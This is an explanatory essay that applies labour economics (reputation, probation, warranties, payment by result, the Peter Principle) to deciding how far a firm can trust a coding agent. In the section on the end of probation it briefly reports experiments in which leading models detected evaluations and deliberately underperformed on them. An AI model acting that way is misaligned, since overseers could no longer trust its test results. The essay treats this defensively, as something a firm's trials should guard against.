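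A single discount is still crude, because an update may improve the agent's work on web pages but worsen its work on databases. A firm with enough results should keep a separate record for each kind of bug. It should also adjust the starting estimate if the provider's past updates have usually improved the agent.

### Reputation in a simulated market

A firm may not know when a provider has changed the model. One answer is to let all results fade with age, as Chiu and colleagues do in AI-Work, a simulated marketplace where agents bid for jobs or spend a round training instead. The marketplace keeps two running totals for each agent and type of task, r for good work and s for bad. When an agent receives a score y between 0 and 1, the totals become

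r ← λr + y and s ← λs + (1 − y).

The agent's public reputation is then

(r + Wa)/(r + s + W),

where a is the average of recent scores on that type of task across all agents. This is the Beta prior again, except that each new score multiplies the weight of the older ones by λ.

The simulation usually sets λ to 0.5 and W to 1. The two totals can never add up to more than 2, so an agent's whole history counts for no more than two fresh scores, and the average of other agents' work always gets at least a third of the weight. If the firm used these settings for its bugs, with a at 0.5, one failure after a long run of successes would lower an agent's reputation from 0.83 to 0.50. With λ at 0.85, the same failure would lower it from 0.93 to 0.80.

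Such a short memory does little harm in the main simulations, where an agent's score on a job is its true skill, give or take about 5 percent, so one job is nearly enough to measure that skill. A passed or failed bug fix is much less informative, and a firm that forgot such results this quickly would be reacting mostly to chance. If the firm knows when the agent's version changed, it does better to discount all earlier results heavily, once, at that date.

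**Newcomers.** An agent with no history starts with the community average, a. Chiu and colleagues describe this as a starting point for new entrants, but the set of agents is fixed throughout each simulation, so no agent enters late. An agent that bids but wins no work can still build a reputation, because it gets some training and the marketplace publishes a benchmark score whenever an agent trains. In the main simulations, that score equals the agent's true skill exactly. Pallais's newcomers had no such way to prove themselves, and real benchmarks are far less accurate.

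In a real marketplace, starting new agents at the average reputation could also reward providers for abandoning a bad record. Under the simulation's usual settings, an agent that consistently scores 0.3 where the average is 0.6 would settle at a reputation of 0.4. Its provider could raise that to 0.6 by registering the agent again under a new name. A lower starting reputation would remove that incentive but make it harder for good newcomers to find work.

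Newcomers can compete on price to some extent. Clients in the simulation rank agents by reputation to the power 0.6, divided by the bid (as a share of the client's budget) to the power 0.4. An agent with a reputation of 0.5 has to bid less than half the budget to outrank one with a reputation of 0.8 that bids the full budget.

**Concentration.** Agents can take several jobs at once, so those with the best reputations can win much of the work. Chiu and colleagues measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents do equally well and close to 1 if one takes nearly everything. Among agents that acted at random, the coefficient fell from 0.70 with one type of task to 0.24 with 64 types, each with its own reputation. With 64 language-model agents, it was 0.66 for four types of task and 0.57 for 16.

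When clients concentrate their hiring on a few agents, they learn more slowly about the rest, since an agent that nobody hires produces no results. Chiu and colleagues worry that clients might all settle on one leading agent and stop trying others, and suggest that platforms could give agents with lower reputations a better chance of being matched with jobs.

An agent's popularity is weaker evidence of its competence than its results are. In one set of simulations, the language-model agents all ran on GPT-5 but had different instructions. Agents told to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead each won 14.3 percent of the market, compared with 9.7 percent for agents with a standard prompt. Their average reputation was slightly lower, at 2.83 out of 5 against 2.97. They were better at choosing and pricing their bids, but that skill doesn't improve the work a client receives.

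### Two ways a record can mislead

The calculations so far assume that the firm knows which patches failed. In practice it may count a patch as a success because nobody has complained. If the agent's true success rate is p and the firm notices a share d of the failures, the record shows a success rate of

1 − d(1 − p).

An agent that fixes 70 percent of bugs will appear to fix 85 percent if half its failures go unnoticed. The firm will delegate without review and lose an average of $50 per bug. A longer record won't correct the 85 percent estimate and will only make the firm more certain of it.

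The error can also reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose one agent fixes 80 percent of bugs and the firm notices nine in ten of its failures, while another fixes 70 percent and the firm notices only three in ten of its failures. On record, their success rates will be 82 and 91 percent. A firm that always keeps the agent with the better record will tend to favour agents whose mistakes are hard to spot. New versions have a similar advantage, since the firm has had less time to notice their failures.

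The firm can correct for this by closely re-examining a random sample of the patches it has accepted. Suppose the record shows 850 successes in 1,000 bugs, and the firm finds that nine of 50 sampled successes are faulty. The true rate is then about 0.85 × 0.82, or 0.70. The sample should be random, because choosing patches that already look suspicious would make the agent seem worse than it is. The re-examination also has to go beyond the tests the patches have passed, since METR's maintainers found many unacceptable patches that had passed such tests.

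An accurate record can still mislead a firm about tasks that aren't in it. In the queue described earlier, the agent fixes routine bugs with probability 0.95 and hard ones with probability 0.6. A careful firm delegates only the routine bugs, so the agent's recorded success rate is 0.95. A manager sees that rate and gives the agent the hard bugs too, and the firm loses an average of $100 on each. The record contained no hard bugs, so the manager couldn't have learned from it that the agent was worse at them.

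Comparing the agent with engineers has the same problem. If the engineers get only the hard bugs and fix 85 percent of them, the agent looks better with its 95 percent, even though it would do much worse on the hard bugs.

Keeping separate records for different kinds of bug solves only part of the problem. An engineer who delegates some database bugs will probably choose those that look simple, without recording how she chose them. The agent's record on database bugs then covers only the easy ones. The same problem, range restriction, affected the research on hiring tests.

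To find out how the agent does on the bugs the engineers would have kept, the firm has to give it a random sample of them and review the patches. This needn't be expensive. With a $40 review that catches 90 percent of bad patches, giving the agent a hard bug is worth an average of $4 more than leaving the bug alone. With a $5 review, it is worth $39 more, so the firm was wrong to keep the hard bugs from the agent.

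## Probation, warranties and payment by result

A new agent has no track record at a firm until the firm gives it real work. Employers have the same problem with new employees and often hire them on probation, a trial period during which the employer can easily dismiss them. Probation discourages people who expect to fail from applying, and it shows the employer how well the others do the job.

### Trials that deter weak applicants

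Salop and Salop (1976), in *Self-Selection and Turnover in the Labor Market*, considered firms that lose money whenever a worker quits. Such a firm can attract people who intend to stay if it pays less at the start and more later. Guasch and Weiss (1981), in *Self-Selection in the Labor Market*, extended this kind of reasoning to ability.

Suppose an able contractor can earn $6,000 a month elsewhere and a less able one $4,000. The firm can't tell them apart. It offers a month's trial at pay t, followed by a month of regular work at pay s for anyone who passes. Able contractors always pass, while less able ones pass with probability 0.2 and otherwise return to earning $4,000. An able contractor will apply if

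t + s ≥ 12,000,

and a less able one will stay away if

t + 0.2s + 0.8 × 4,000 ≤ 8,000.

Paying $2,600 for the trial month and $9,500 afterwards satisfies both conditions. The able contractor earns $12,100, which is $100 more than he would earn elsewhere, and the less able one expects $7,700, which is $300 less than he would earn elsewhere. If the firm instead paid $6,050 in both months, the able contractor would still earn $12,100, but the less able one would expect $10,460 and so would apply.

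A less accurate trial requires more extreme pay. If less able contractors passed half the time, the firm could keep them away only by paying nothing for the trial and $12,000 afterwards. If they passed more often, applicants would have to pay to take part. Guasch and Weiss (1982) allowed for such a fee in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Wage—Productivity Gaps*. In their model, under one assumption about how productivity varies, workers' pay minus the fee is more than they produce if they pass the test and less if they fail.

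Applicants also need a realistic idea of their own ability. A less able contractor who wrongly thinks he has an even chance of passing would expect $9,350 from the $2,600 trial, so he would apply.

Some evidence suggests that probation has this effect on real applicants. Loh (1994), in *Employment Probation as a Sorting Mechanism*, used a 1982 survey of American employers and found that workers in jobs with probation tended to be more efficient and less likely to quit than those in jobs without it. Loh's explanation is that people who doubt they will last avoid such jobs, while confident people accept them for their usually higher wages. But employers who use probation may also choose their workers more carefully, which would produce a similar pattern.

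Probation, warranties and payment by result don't work on a coding agent with no stake of its own. It gives up no other income by entering a trial and gains nothing from being kept on, so an agent that fixes half of all bugs will enter as readily as one that fixes 90 percent.

### Trials as an option to learn

A trial can be useful even when it deters nobody. In Jovanovic (1979), *Job Matching and the Theory of Turnover*, nobody knows in advance how productive a worker will be in a particular job, but they learn more the longer the worker stays. Productivity depends on the match between worker and job, so someone who does badly in one job may do well in another. Workers leave when they learn that the match is poor. An agent's probability of success similarly depends on the task.

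Uncertainty about an agent's competence is valuable to a firm that can stop using the agent after a trial. The agent that was equally likely to fix 90 or 50 percent of a firm's bugs was worth an average of $25 per bug after the trial, because the firm would keep it only if it turned out to fix 90 percent. An agent known to fix 70 percent has the same average success rate, but without review it would be worth nothing to the firm.

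Kuhnen and Oyer (2012), in *Exploration for Human Capital*, call this an "option to learn" and compare it to a company's option to abandon a project. In their model, a trial is worth more when the firm is less sure how productive a worker will be and when replacing workers is expensive. They tested the model on the recruitment of American MBA students, who typically do a summer internship between their two years of study. Employers were considerably more interested in students without experience in their industry when hiring interns than when hiring permanent staff. The difference was larger at firms with high turnover costs, such as small companies.

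A firm that rents a coding agent can usually stop using it at short notice, but it can't undo every consequence of a bad agent so easily. A faulty patch may already have damaged customers' records, or the firm may have let its engineers go because it expected the agent to replace them. The firm should therefore run a formal trial before it deploys the agent's patches or lets engineers go.

### What happens when probation ends

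A well-known weakness of human probation is that people may behave better while their jobs are at risk. *The effect of employment protection on worker effort* (Ichino and Riphahn, 2005) followed 545 men and 313 women for a year each. A large Italian bank had hired them for white-collar jobs between January 1993 and February 1995. The bank could easily dismiss them during their first 12 weeks, after which they gained legal protection. Days absent per week rose significantly once protection began, particularly among men.

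The timing is the strongest part of the evidence, because absences jumped suddenly. Ichino and Riphahn argue that the rise would have been gradual if people had been learning what colleagues considered acceptable or becoming less anxious to make an impression. The study covers one bank and only one aspect of effort, but an employer who had used the first 12 weeks to predict absences for the rest of the year would have predicted too few.

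An agent with no stake has no reason to work less hard after a trial. But a footnote in *Intelligent AI Delegation* cites controlled experiments in which leading models detected evaluations or deliberately underperformed on them. A firm can reduce the risk that the agent behaves differently in a trial by using real bugs and giving it the same instructions then as afterwards.

However, the provider may have a reason to run a better model until the customer commits. The firm can compare the last 100 bugs of the trial with the first 100 afterwards, looking for the kind of jump that Ichino and Riphahn found. If the provider had replaced a model that fixes 90 percent of bugs with one that fixes 60 percent, the difference in fix rates would be about five times its standard error, so the firm would almost certainly notice.

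### A staged trial for a coding agent

*Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends adjusting oversight to the task, with stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it. A firm can apply this to its bug queue by giving the agent more freedom in stages. The table assumes that a correct patch is worth $100, an undetected failure costs $400, and a $40 check by an engineer catches 90 percent of bad patches.

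| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Works on a copy of the code while engineers fix every bug as usual | To move on, at least 12 of 20 random bugs fixed and no forbidden actions |
| Reversible work, fully checked | Writes patches that the firm can withdraw; an engineer checks each one | To move on, at least 186 of 200 patches correct |
| Sampled checks | Continues with the same kinds of bug; an engineer checks one patch in ten, chosen at random | To stay, no more than two failures in each batch of 20 checks |

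During shadow running, the firm doesn't use the agent's patches, so a bad one can't hurt customers. Engineers still fix every bug, including the hard ones they would normally keep for themselves, so the firm can test the agent on the whole queue. They should finish their own repairs before looking at the agent's, because its patch might influence theirs. The firm should also check the logs for anything the agent tried to do without permission.

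The standard for leaving this stage can be low. Delegating with a $40 check is worthwhile if the agent succeeds more than 57 percent of the time. If the firm began by treating all success rates as equally likely, 12 successes out of 20 give an estimate of 59 percent. An agent that fixes only half of the bugs has a 25 percent chance of reaching 12, but delegating to it would cost the firm an average of only $10 per bug, and the full checks in the next stage would soon expose the mistake.

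**Reversible work.** The agent can now change the real product, as long as the firm can restore the previous version. It might correct how a page is displayed, but not rewrite customer records. The firm needs much stronger evidence before it stops checking every patch, because once it stops, it will miss most of the agent's failures. At these prices, full checking is worthwhile until the success rate reaches 89 percent. If the firm stopped checking an agent that succeeds only 80 percent of the time, it would be worse off by an average of $32 per bug and might not find out for a long time.

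An agent with a true success rate of 89 percent has less than a 4 percent chance of getting at least 186 of 200 patches right, while an agent with a rate of 95 percent has a 92 percent chance. Checking all 200 patches from the better agent costs the firm about $4,400 more than leaving them unchecked. The firm should delay the final count until any faults the engineers missed have had time to appear.

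**Sampled checks.** Once an agent succeeds 95 percent of the time, a $40 check prevents an average loss of only $18. The firm still checks one patch in ten to detect whether the agent gets worse, at a net cost of $2.20 per bug, averaged over the whole queue. If three or more patches in a batch of 20 checks fail, the firm goes back to checking everything. This happens in about 8 percent of batches if the agent still succeeds 95 percent of the time, and in about 79 percent if its success rate has dropped to 80 percent.

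The firm should write this rule down in advance. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that people can quickly lose trust in an automated system after an unexpected error. Even at a 95 percent success rate, almost two thirds of batches will include at least one failure, so a manager who dropped the agent at its first mistake would lose a good agent.

### When the provider is the applicant

A trial can't deter the agent, but it can deter the provider, which, unlike the agent, gains from keeping the customer. Suppose the firm requires 17 successes in a trial of 20 bugs and charges the provider $1,000 toward the cost of the trial. A provider that passes gets a contract worth $20,000 in profit.

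An agent that fixes 90 percent of the bugs passes with probability 0.87, so its provider gains about $16,300 on average after paying the fee. An agent that fixes half passes about once in 800 trials, so its provider loses $974 on average. Any fee between $26 and about $17,300 would attract the good agent's provider and deter the other. The firm has far more room to set the fee than it had to set the contractors' pay, because 20 bugs distinguish the two agents very well.

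This sorting works only if the provider knows which kind of agent it has. A provider that thought the two kinds equally likely would expect to gain about $7,700 and would enter the trial. The trial would then be useful only for what both sides learned from it.

### Warranties as signals

A provider can also take responsibility for failures after the sale. According to Grossman's summary, Spence's 1977 model predicts that firms with better products will offer larger warranties because they expect to pay out less often. Promising $100 for each bad patch costs a provider an average of $10 per bug if its agent succeeds 90 percent of the time and $50 if it succeeds half the time. If customers will pay $30 more per bug for the warranty, only the provider with the better agent gains by offering it.

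In Spence's model, buyers need to know how warranties relate to quality across many competing sellers. Grossman considers a single seller whom buyers have never dealt with, and shows that buyers can protect themselves by insisting on a full warranty, which makes them equally well off whether the product works or fails. In the bug example, a full warranty would be $500, the difference between gaining $100 and losing $400. The firm could then pay up to $100 per bug, whatever the agent's success rate.

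Suppose the provider instead offers a partial warranty of $200 at a lower price of $60. The table compares this with a full warranty at $100, ignoring the cost of running the agent.

| Agent's success rate | Provider's profit, full warranty | Provider's profit, partial warranty | Firm's gain, partial warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | $50 | $40 | $10 |
| 0.80 | $0 | $20 | −$20 |
| 0.75 | −$25 | $10 | −$35 |

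The firm breaks even under the full warranty, so the provider can do better with the partial one only when the firm does worse. A firm that understands this will refuse a partial warranty, because it will infer that the provider's agent succeeds less than 87 percent of the time. A provider that can sell only with a full warranty makes a profit only if its agent succeeds more than 80 percent of the time. This is the same threshold the firm would use for delegating without review, but now the provider has to judge whether the agent meets it.

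A warranty deters weak sellers only if buyers claim on it. Golding (1982), in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, modelled a market in which half the buyers never claim. A firm's incentive to improve quality then depends on the size of the warranty multiplied by the share of its buyers who claim. Many combinations of warranty and quality could persist in this market, so a warranty is a less reliable guide to quality. In a second version of the model, sellers also choose how difficult it is to claim, and they have no incentive to minimise the difficulty.

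A firm that overlooks bad patches is much like a buyer who never claims. Under the full warranty, an agent that fixes half of all bugs would cost its provider an average of $250 per bug if the firm claimed for every failure. If the firm claims for fewer than 40 percent of failures, that average falls below $100, and the provider can profitably offer the full warranty on a bad agent.

A full warranty also gives the firm less reason to be careful. If an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time, a $5 review that catches nine in ten bad patches prevents an average loss of $36 per bug. A fully covered firm would skip the review, because the provider pays for the failures. It might also write vaguer bug reports, or give the agent only its worst code. Grossman's main argument assumes that buyers cannot affect the chance of failure, and he recognises that a full warranty may not be the best contract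 when they can. The provider could reasonably exclude patches that the firm hadn't reviewed and bugs outside an agreed part of the code.

### Payment by result

Grossman's examples include a lawyer who charges $10,000 for winning a case and $1,000 for losing it. Some AI providers use similar pricing. Intercom charges $0.99 per outcome for Fin, an agent that answers customers' questions for other businesses, and bills at most one outcome per conversation, however many actions Fin takes. In *How Much Does Intercom Fin Cost in 2026?*, a guide from the competing vendor Macha, Abbas (2026) adds that businesses using Fin with another company's help desk pay for at least 50 outcomes a month, and that Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin identifies a promising sales lead.

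The definition of success matters more than the price. According to Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom launched Fin in 2023 at the same 99 cents, but charged only when a customer confirmed that the answer had solved the problem. Under its current terms, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer asks for no more help after Fin's last answer, and Abbas reports that 24 hours without a reply is enough.

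Suppose Fin handles 1,000 conversations and solves the customer's problem in 500 of them. In another 200, the customer gives up and leaves, and in the remaining 300 the customer asks for a person. If silence counts as success, the business pays for 700 outcomes at $0.99 each, or $693, which is $1.39 for each problem solved. Intercom earns as much from a customer who gives up as from one who is satisfied. If the business paid only for confirmed solutions, and only 300 of the 500 satisfied customers confirmed, Intercom would earn $297 and go unpaid for the other 200 problems it solved.

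Even with a perfect definition of success, payment by result is a much weaker guarantee than a warranty. When the agent fails, the provider loses its fee and the cost of the run, but the firm bears the damage. Suppose a provider charges $20 for each correct patch and spends $5 on every attempt. It makes money if its agent succeeds more than 25 percent of the time, but the firm needs a success rate above 80 percent to delegate without review. The firm therefore learns very little about whether the agent is good enough from the provider's willingness to accept these terms.

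The two sides also have to agree on who decides whether a patch is correct. If the firm decides, it can use a good patch and claim that it failed, while a provider that decides can count any patch that passes a weak test. One compromise is to pay only if the patch is still in the product after 90 days, so that the firm can't keep a patch without paying for it. The firm would still pay for patches with faults it hadn't noticed, so the contract should also require refunds if a later inspection finds them.

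An insurer could cover the damage that a refund doesn't. Buyers could also learn about the agent's reliability from the premium, because an insurer that charged $60 per bug and paid $500 for each bad patch would lose money if more than 12 percent of patches were bad. The insurer would therefore have a reason to test the agent, even if the provider didn't know how good it was. But failures of the same agent at different firms aren't independent. If an update lowered the agent's success rate from 90 to 80 percent, the insurer's expected payout would double from $50 to $100 per bug for all those customers at once. An insurer would probably want to limit how many customers it covered for any one model, or require new tests after each update.

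## Early successes and promotion beyond competence

A firm whose agent has done well on small bugs may want to give it bigger work, such as redesigning the system the bugs come from. Firms promote people in much the same way. In their satire *The Peter Principle* (1969), Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull wrote that "in a hierarchy, every employee tends to rise to his level of incompetence". Employees who do well keep getting promoted until they reach a job they do badly, so a firm that never demotes anyone ends up with many people in such jobs.

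### Why performance falls after promotion

Lazear (2004), in *The Peter Principle*, an article named after the book, argued that performance would fall after promotion even if employers made no mistakes. Performance depends partly on lasting ability and partly on luck. People who perform well enough to be promoted have usually been lucky as well as able, and they are unlikely to be as lucky in the next job. In his extreme example, a firm promotes everyone who tosses three heads in a row. One person in eight qualifies, and seven in eight of those promoted fail to do it again.

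The working-paper version, Lazear (2003), includes a more realistic case. Ability and luck both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the firm sees only their sum. A worker with ability A produces 1 + 0.5A in an easy job and A in a difficult one, so workers with ability above 2 produce more in the difficult job.

Suppose the firm treats scores as exact measures of ability and promotes everyone who scores above 2, about 8 percent of workers. Their average score is 2.64. Luck varies as much as ability does, so half of that average is luck, and their average ability is only 1.32. They produce an average of 1.32 in the difficult job but would have produced 1.66 in the easy one.

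The firm can correct for this by raising the bar. Its best estimate of a worker's ability is half the score, so it should promote only people who score above 4. About one worker in 430 does so. Those workers score 4.42 on average and have an average ability of 2.21. Their performance still falls by half after promotion, but they produce more in the difficult job than they would have in the easy one. If the standard deviation of luck were only 0.1, the bar would be 2.02. (Lazear prints 4.01 and 2.08, slightly above the exact values.)

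When most candidates suit the harder job, the firm should instead set the bar below the break-even point, because a low score is more likely to be bad luck.

**A change in the skills required.** Lazear also considers a version in which part of a worker's performance comes from skill specific to the current job. Unlike luck, this skill lasts, but it doesn't help in the next job. The difference matters to a firm that waits for more evidence. Suppose general ability, job-specific skill and luck each have a standard deviation of 1, and the firm averages several independent results before deciding. The table shows the average score a worker needs before the firm should expect a general ability of 2.

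| Results averaged | Bar if only luck matters | Bar if job-specific skill matters too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Luck averages out over a long trial, so the first bar approaches 2. Job-specific skill remains however long the trial, so even with a perfect measure of someone's performance in the old job, the firm has to discount it by half.

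Lazear sees the rarity of demotions as a sign that most promotions are right. This is weak evidence, since an employer may keep a poor manager in place to avoid the humiliation and resentment that a demotion would cause.

Performance can also decline after a promotion because workers try harder while competing for it and ease off once the firm has decided. Lazear points out that the losers' performance can help tell this apart from luck. It should fall too if effort is the cause, but rise if luck is the cause, because the losers probably had bad luck before the decision.

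### When the best sellers become managers

Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, tested the idea on 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011. The firms promoted 1,553 of them to manager. Sales work suits the test because firms record how much each person sells. Managing a sales team is a different job that involves coaching, setting quotas and assigning territories. Benson and colleagues measured a manager's quality by how much the same workers' sales changed when those workers joined or left that manager's team.

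A worker with twice the sales of a similar colleague was 32 percent more likely to be promoted to manager in a given month, and the top seller in a team was almost three times as likely as the average worker. But among those who became managers, having sold twice as much before promotion was associated with a 6.1 percent drop in each subordinate's sales.

That drop alone doesn't show that firms chose badly, because a firm that promotes a mediocre seller has probably seen some other sign of a good manager, and the mediocre sellers it passed over might have been terrible managers. Benson and colleagues therefore compared borderline cases, people who became managers only because their firm was promoting unusually many workers that month. Among them, those from the bottom third of sellers did best as managers and those from the top third did worst, which suggests that firms set a lower standard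 of management ability for their best sellers. The estimated gap is about a factor of three in subordinates' sales, but it is imprecise, so its direction is more reliable than its size.

Benson and colleagues then predicted how well each worker would perform as a manager. Promoting the best predicted manager in each team would have raised subordinates' sales by about 30 percent compared with the firms' actual choices. Even promoting a random teammate would have raised sales by about 12 percent.

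Luck alone can't explain these results. If it did, the best seller would still be the best choice for manager, though by a smaller margin than the sales figures suggest. But Benson and colleagues found that top sellers made worse managers. The result was slightly stronger for managers who took over a team other than their own, so it doesn't come from the end of a team's lucky streak. The remaining explanation is that the two jobs require different skills.

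The firms may still have had good reason to promote people for their sales, because the prospect of promotion motivates people to sell. Workers who had outsold a newly promoted teammate were 23 percentage points less likely to be with the firm a year later than otherwise similar colleagues who had not. Firms also relied less on sales when choosing managers for larger teams, where a poor manager does more damage. The 30 percent estimate leaves out any sales that would be lost if ambitious sellers gave up or left.

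Matthias Fahn and Nicholas Klein theorize that firms promote overconfident workers because these workers overestimate their chances of further promotion and so accept that prospect in place of pay, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Peter Principle and exploiting overconfident workers* (2025).

### From bug fixes to a redesign

When a coding agent moves from small bugs to a redesign, both luck and the change in required skills affect how well it does. Suppose that, across the agents on the market, the share of small bugs an agent can fix averages 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.14, and the share of redesigns it can complete averages 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose also that the two shares correlate at 0.5, so agents that are good at one tend to be fairly good at the other.

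One agent fixes 19 of 20 small bugs, a rate of 0.95. The firm should first allow for luck. Its prior belief counts as much as ten results, so its estimate of the agent's true rate on small bugs is (7 + 19)/(10 + 20), or 0.87. It should then allow for the change of job. If an agent's true rate on small bugs is q, the best straight-line forecast of its success on a redesign is

0.4 + 0.71(q − 0.7),

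which is 0.52 for this agent. If a failed redesign costs four times what a successful one gains, the firm needs a probability of 0.8 to delegate one without review, so it shouldn't do so.

The change of job matters far more than luck here. If the agent kept fixing small bugs at the same rate of 0.95 for thousands more, luck would no longer matter, but the forecast for a redesign would rise only to 0.58.

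An agent's record on small bugs may be an especially poor guide to how it would handle a redesign, because users may have done most of the planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Such a record mostly shows how well the agent carries out other people's plans, and planning is a large part of a redesign.

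Unlike the employers that Benson and colleagues studied, the firm doesn't need to reward the agent for past work, since an agent with no stake won't try harder in hope of being given the redesign or resign if another agent gets it. The firm can therefore choose whichever agent is likely to do the redesign best. If that is its best bug fixer, another copy can carry on with the queue. The firm can also easily demote an agent, although this doesn't undo a bad redesign that other code already depends on.

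### How people judge what an AI can do next

Managers who have no reason to reward agents may still promote them too far, because they misjudge what a success implies. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose that people engage in "human projection", assuming that whatever is hard for a person is also hard for an AI. People who see an AI solve a hard problem will therefore conclude that it is very able and can surely solve easier ones, and they will conclude that it is hopeless if they see it fail at an easy one. The same reasoning underlies the Rasch model, and it can mislead when the difficulty ratings come from people and the candidate is an AI.

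Dreyfuss and Raux tested the idea with 414 school mathematics questions. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82 percent of them correctly, compared with 67 percent for the average person, but it was no more likely to succeed on the questions that people found easy. The 911 participants who predicted its answers expected it to do better on those questions. For every ten percentage points more people who failed a question, they put the AI's chance of success about three points lower. For human test-takers, the drop was six to seven points. Participants also became more pessimistic about the AI when they saw it fail a question that people find easy, and more optimistic when they saw it solve one that people find hard.

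In a second experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to delegate a question to a person or an AI, and could learn from seeing whether their choice succeeded.

| Type of question | Person's success rate | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Hard for people | 23% | 66% |

Participants then chose who should answer ten more questions of each type. The best choice was to give the AI only the hard ones, which would yield an average of 14.4 correct answers, compared with 13.2 if the AI answered everything. But when the AI had a name and a human-like style, 34 percent of participants gave it everything, and 55 percent made the best choice. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15 percent gave it everything, and 73 percent made the best choice. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact shares are uncertain.

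Projection can also make people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions, and showed about 900 current or expecting parents some of its mistakes. The mistakes were equally useless, but some seemed more reasonable than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is no help, but it seems more reasonable than advice on baby food. Among parents who saw the reasonable mistakes, 49 percent chose to receive a link to the chatbot and 3.3 percent later used it. Among those who saw the unreasonable ones, the figures were 39 percent and 1.3 percent.

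A manager who projects might therefore dismiss a capable agent because of one silly error, or assign it a redesign because it fixed a bug that the firm's engineers couldn't fix.

**How far people generalise.** Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and tests of reasoning. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer one question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they left the estimate unchanged.

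This seems to conflict with the all-or-nothing choices in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, but their questions were all on mathematics, while Vafa and colleagues often paired questions from unrelated subjects. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people generalise between abilities they see as related, such as mathematics and physics, but not between mathematics and literature. A manager probably sees fixing bugs and redesigning software as closely related, so projection is a real risk there.

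Vafa and colleagues also show how a better model can produce worse results. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that people learn first. Suppose a user correctly limits the first model to 100 arithmetic questions but trusts the second with 100 questions of each of the three kinds. If a correct answer gains $1 and a wrong one loses $4, the first model earns $100. The second answers twice as many questions correctly but loses $200.

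In their data, larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes mattered little, but the largest models did worse when mistakes mattered a lot, because people became overconfident after seeing a few good answers. A redesign is closer to the high-stakes case.

These studies used models from 2023 and 2024, so their success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The findings about people may last longer, since users can still judge a newer model as they would a colleague. But many people now have far more experience with AI than these participants had, and may have learned to do this less.

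### How users widen an agent's autonomy

Data from 2025 and 2026 show that users give agents more freedom as they gain experience. At first, Claude Code asked by default for permission before each action. A jc-aiwiki summary of Anthropic's research reports that new users automatically approved every action in 20 percent of their sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

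Experienced users still paid attention to the agent. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, they approved fewer individual steps but interrupted it more often. The jc-aiwiki summary puts their interruption rate at about 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

Growing trust is only one possible explanation. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's own account, notes that some users may simply have changed the default setting to suit their preferences. People whose early sessions went badly may also have stopped using the product, so the experienced users would be the more satisfied people who stayed.

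Anthropic concluded that users give its models less freedom than the models can handle. If so, agents are more often kept below their level of competence than promoted above it. But a firm can make both mistakes with the same agent. It might waste an engineer's time on approving the agent's routine fixes and still trust the agent with a redesign it can't do.

The work has also changed. In Anthropic's later study, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent in seven months, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled, to 20 percent. The estimated value of the average task, based on what similar work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27 percent. Anthropic released better models during this period, so harder assignments may have been justified. The study can't show whether they were, because Anthropic judged success from transcripts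 and couldn't see whether anyone later used the code.

Users who showed more expertise in a task let the agent do more between instructions, about 12 actions per prompt compared with five for novices. This is reassuring because experts are better able to notice a bad plan. Their sessions also ended in verified success more than twice as often.

Providers can widen an agent's autonomy too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that agents on several plans will get more autonomy unless customers choose otherwise. Anthropic says users were approving 97 percent of permission requests, and that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The high approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests were safe or that users had stopped reading them. Either way, a firm's agent could be promoted because the default changed, rather than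 because of anything the firm had learned about it.

### Deciding when to widen an agent's work

A firm can correct for luck by setting a higher bar. Suppose it wants to stop paying for $40 checks on small bugs, which is worthwhile once the agent's success rate reaches 0.89. With the same prior belief as before, it should require 20 successes out of 20, or 91 out of 100. The longer trial can require a lower success rate because luck affects its result less.

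But however high the firm sets the bar for fixing small bugs, clearing it can't justify giving an agent the redesign. Even an agent certain to fix every small bug would have a forecast of only 0.61 for a redesign, well below the 0.8 required. If the two skills were unrelated, raising the bar would not help the firm predict success at redesigns, and if they conflicted, as selling and managing seemed to, the firm would select the wrong agent.

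**Testing on the next job.** The firm can learn much more by testing the agent on redesigns. In the example, all its evidence from small bugs is about as informative as seven redesign results. If the agent then attempted five redesigns and completed two, the forecast would fall from 0.52 to 0.47. If it completed all five, the forecast would rise to 0.72, a bigger gain than thousands more small bugs could produce. The firm could use redesigns its engineers have already finished, starting the agent from the earlier code and asking engineers to judge the plan as well as the result.

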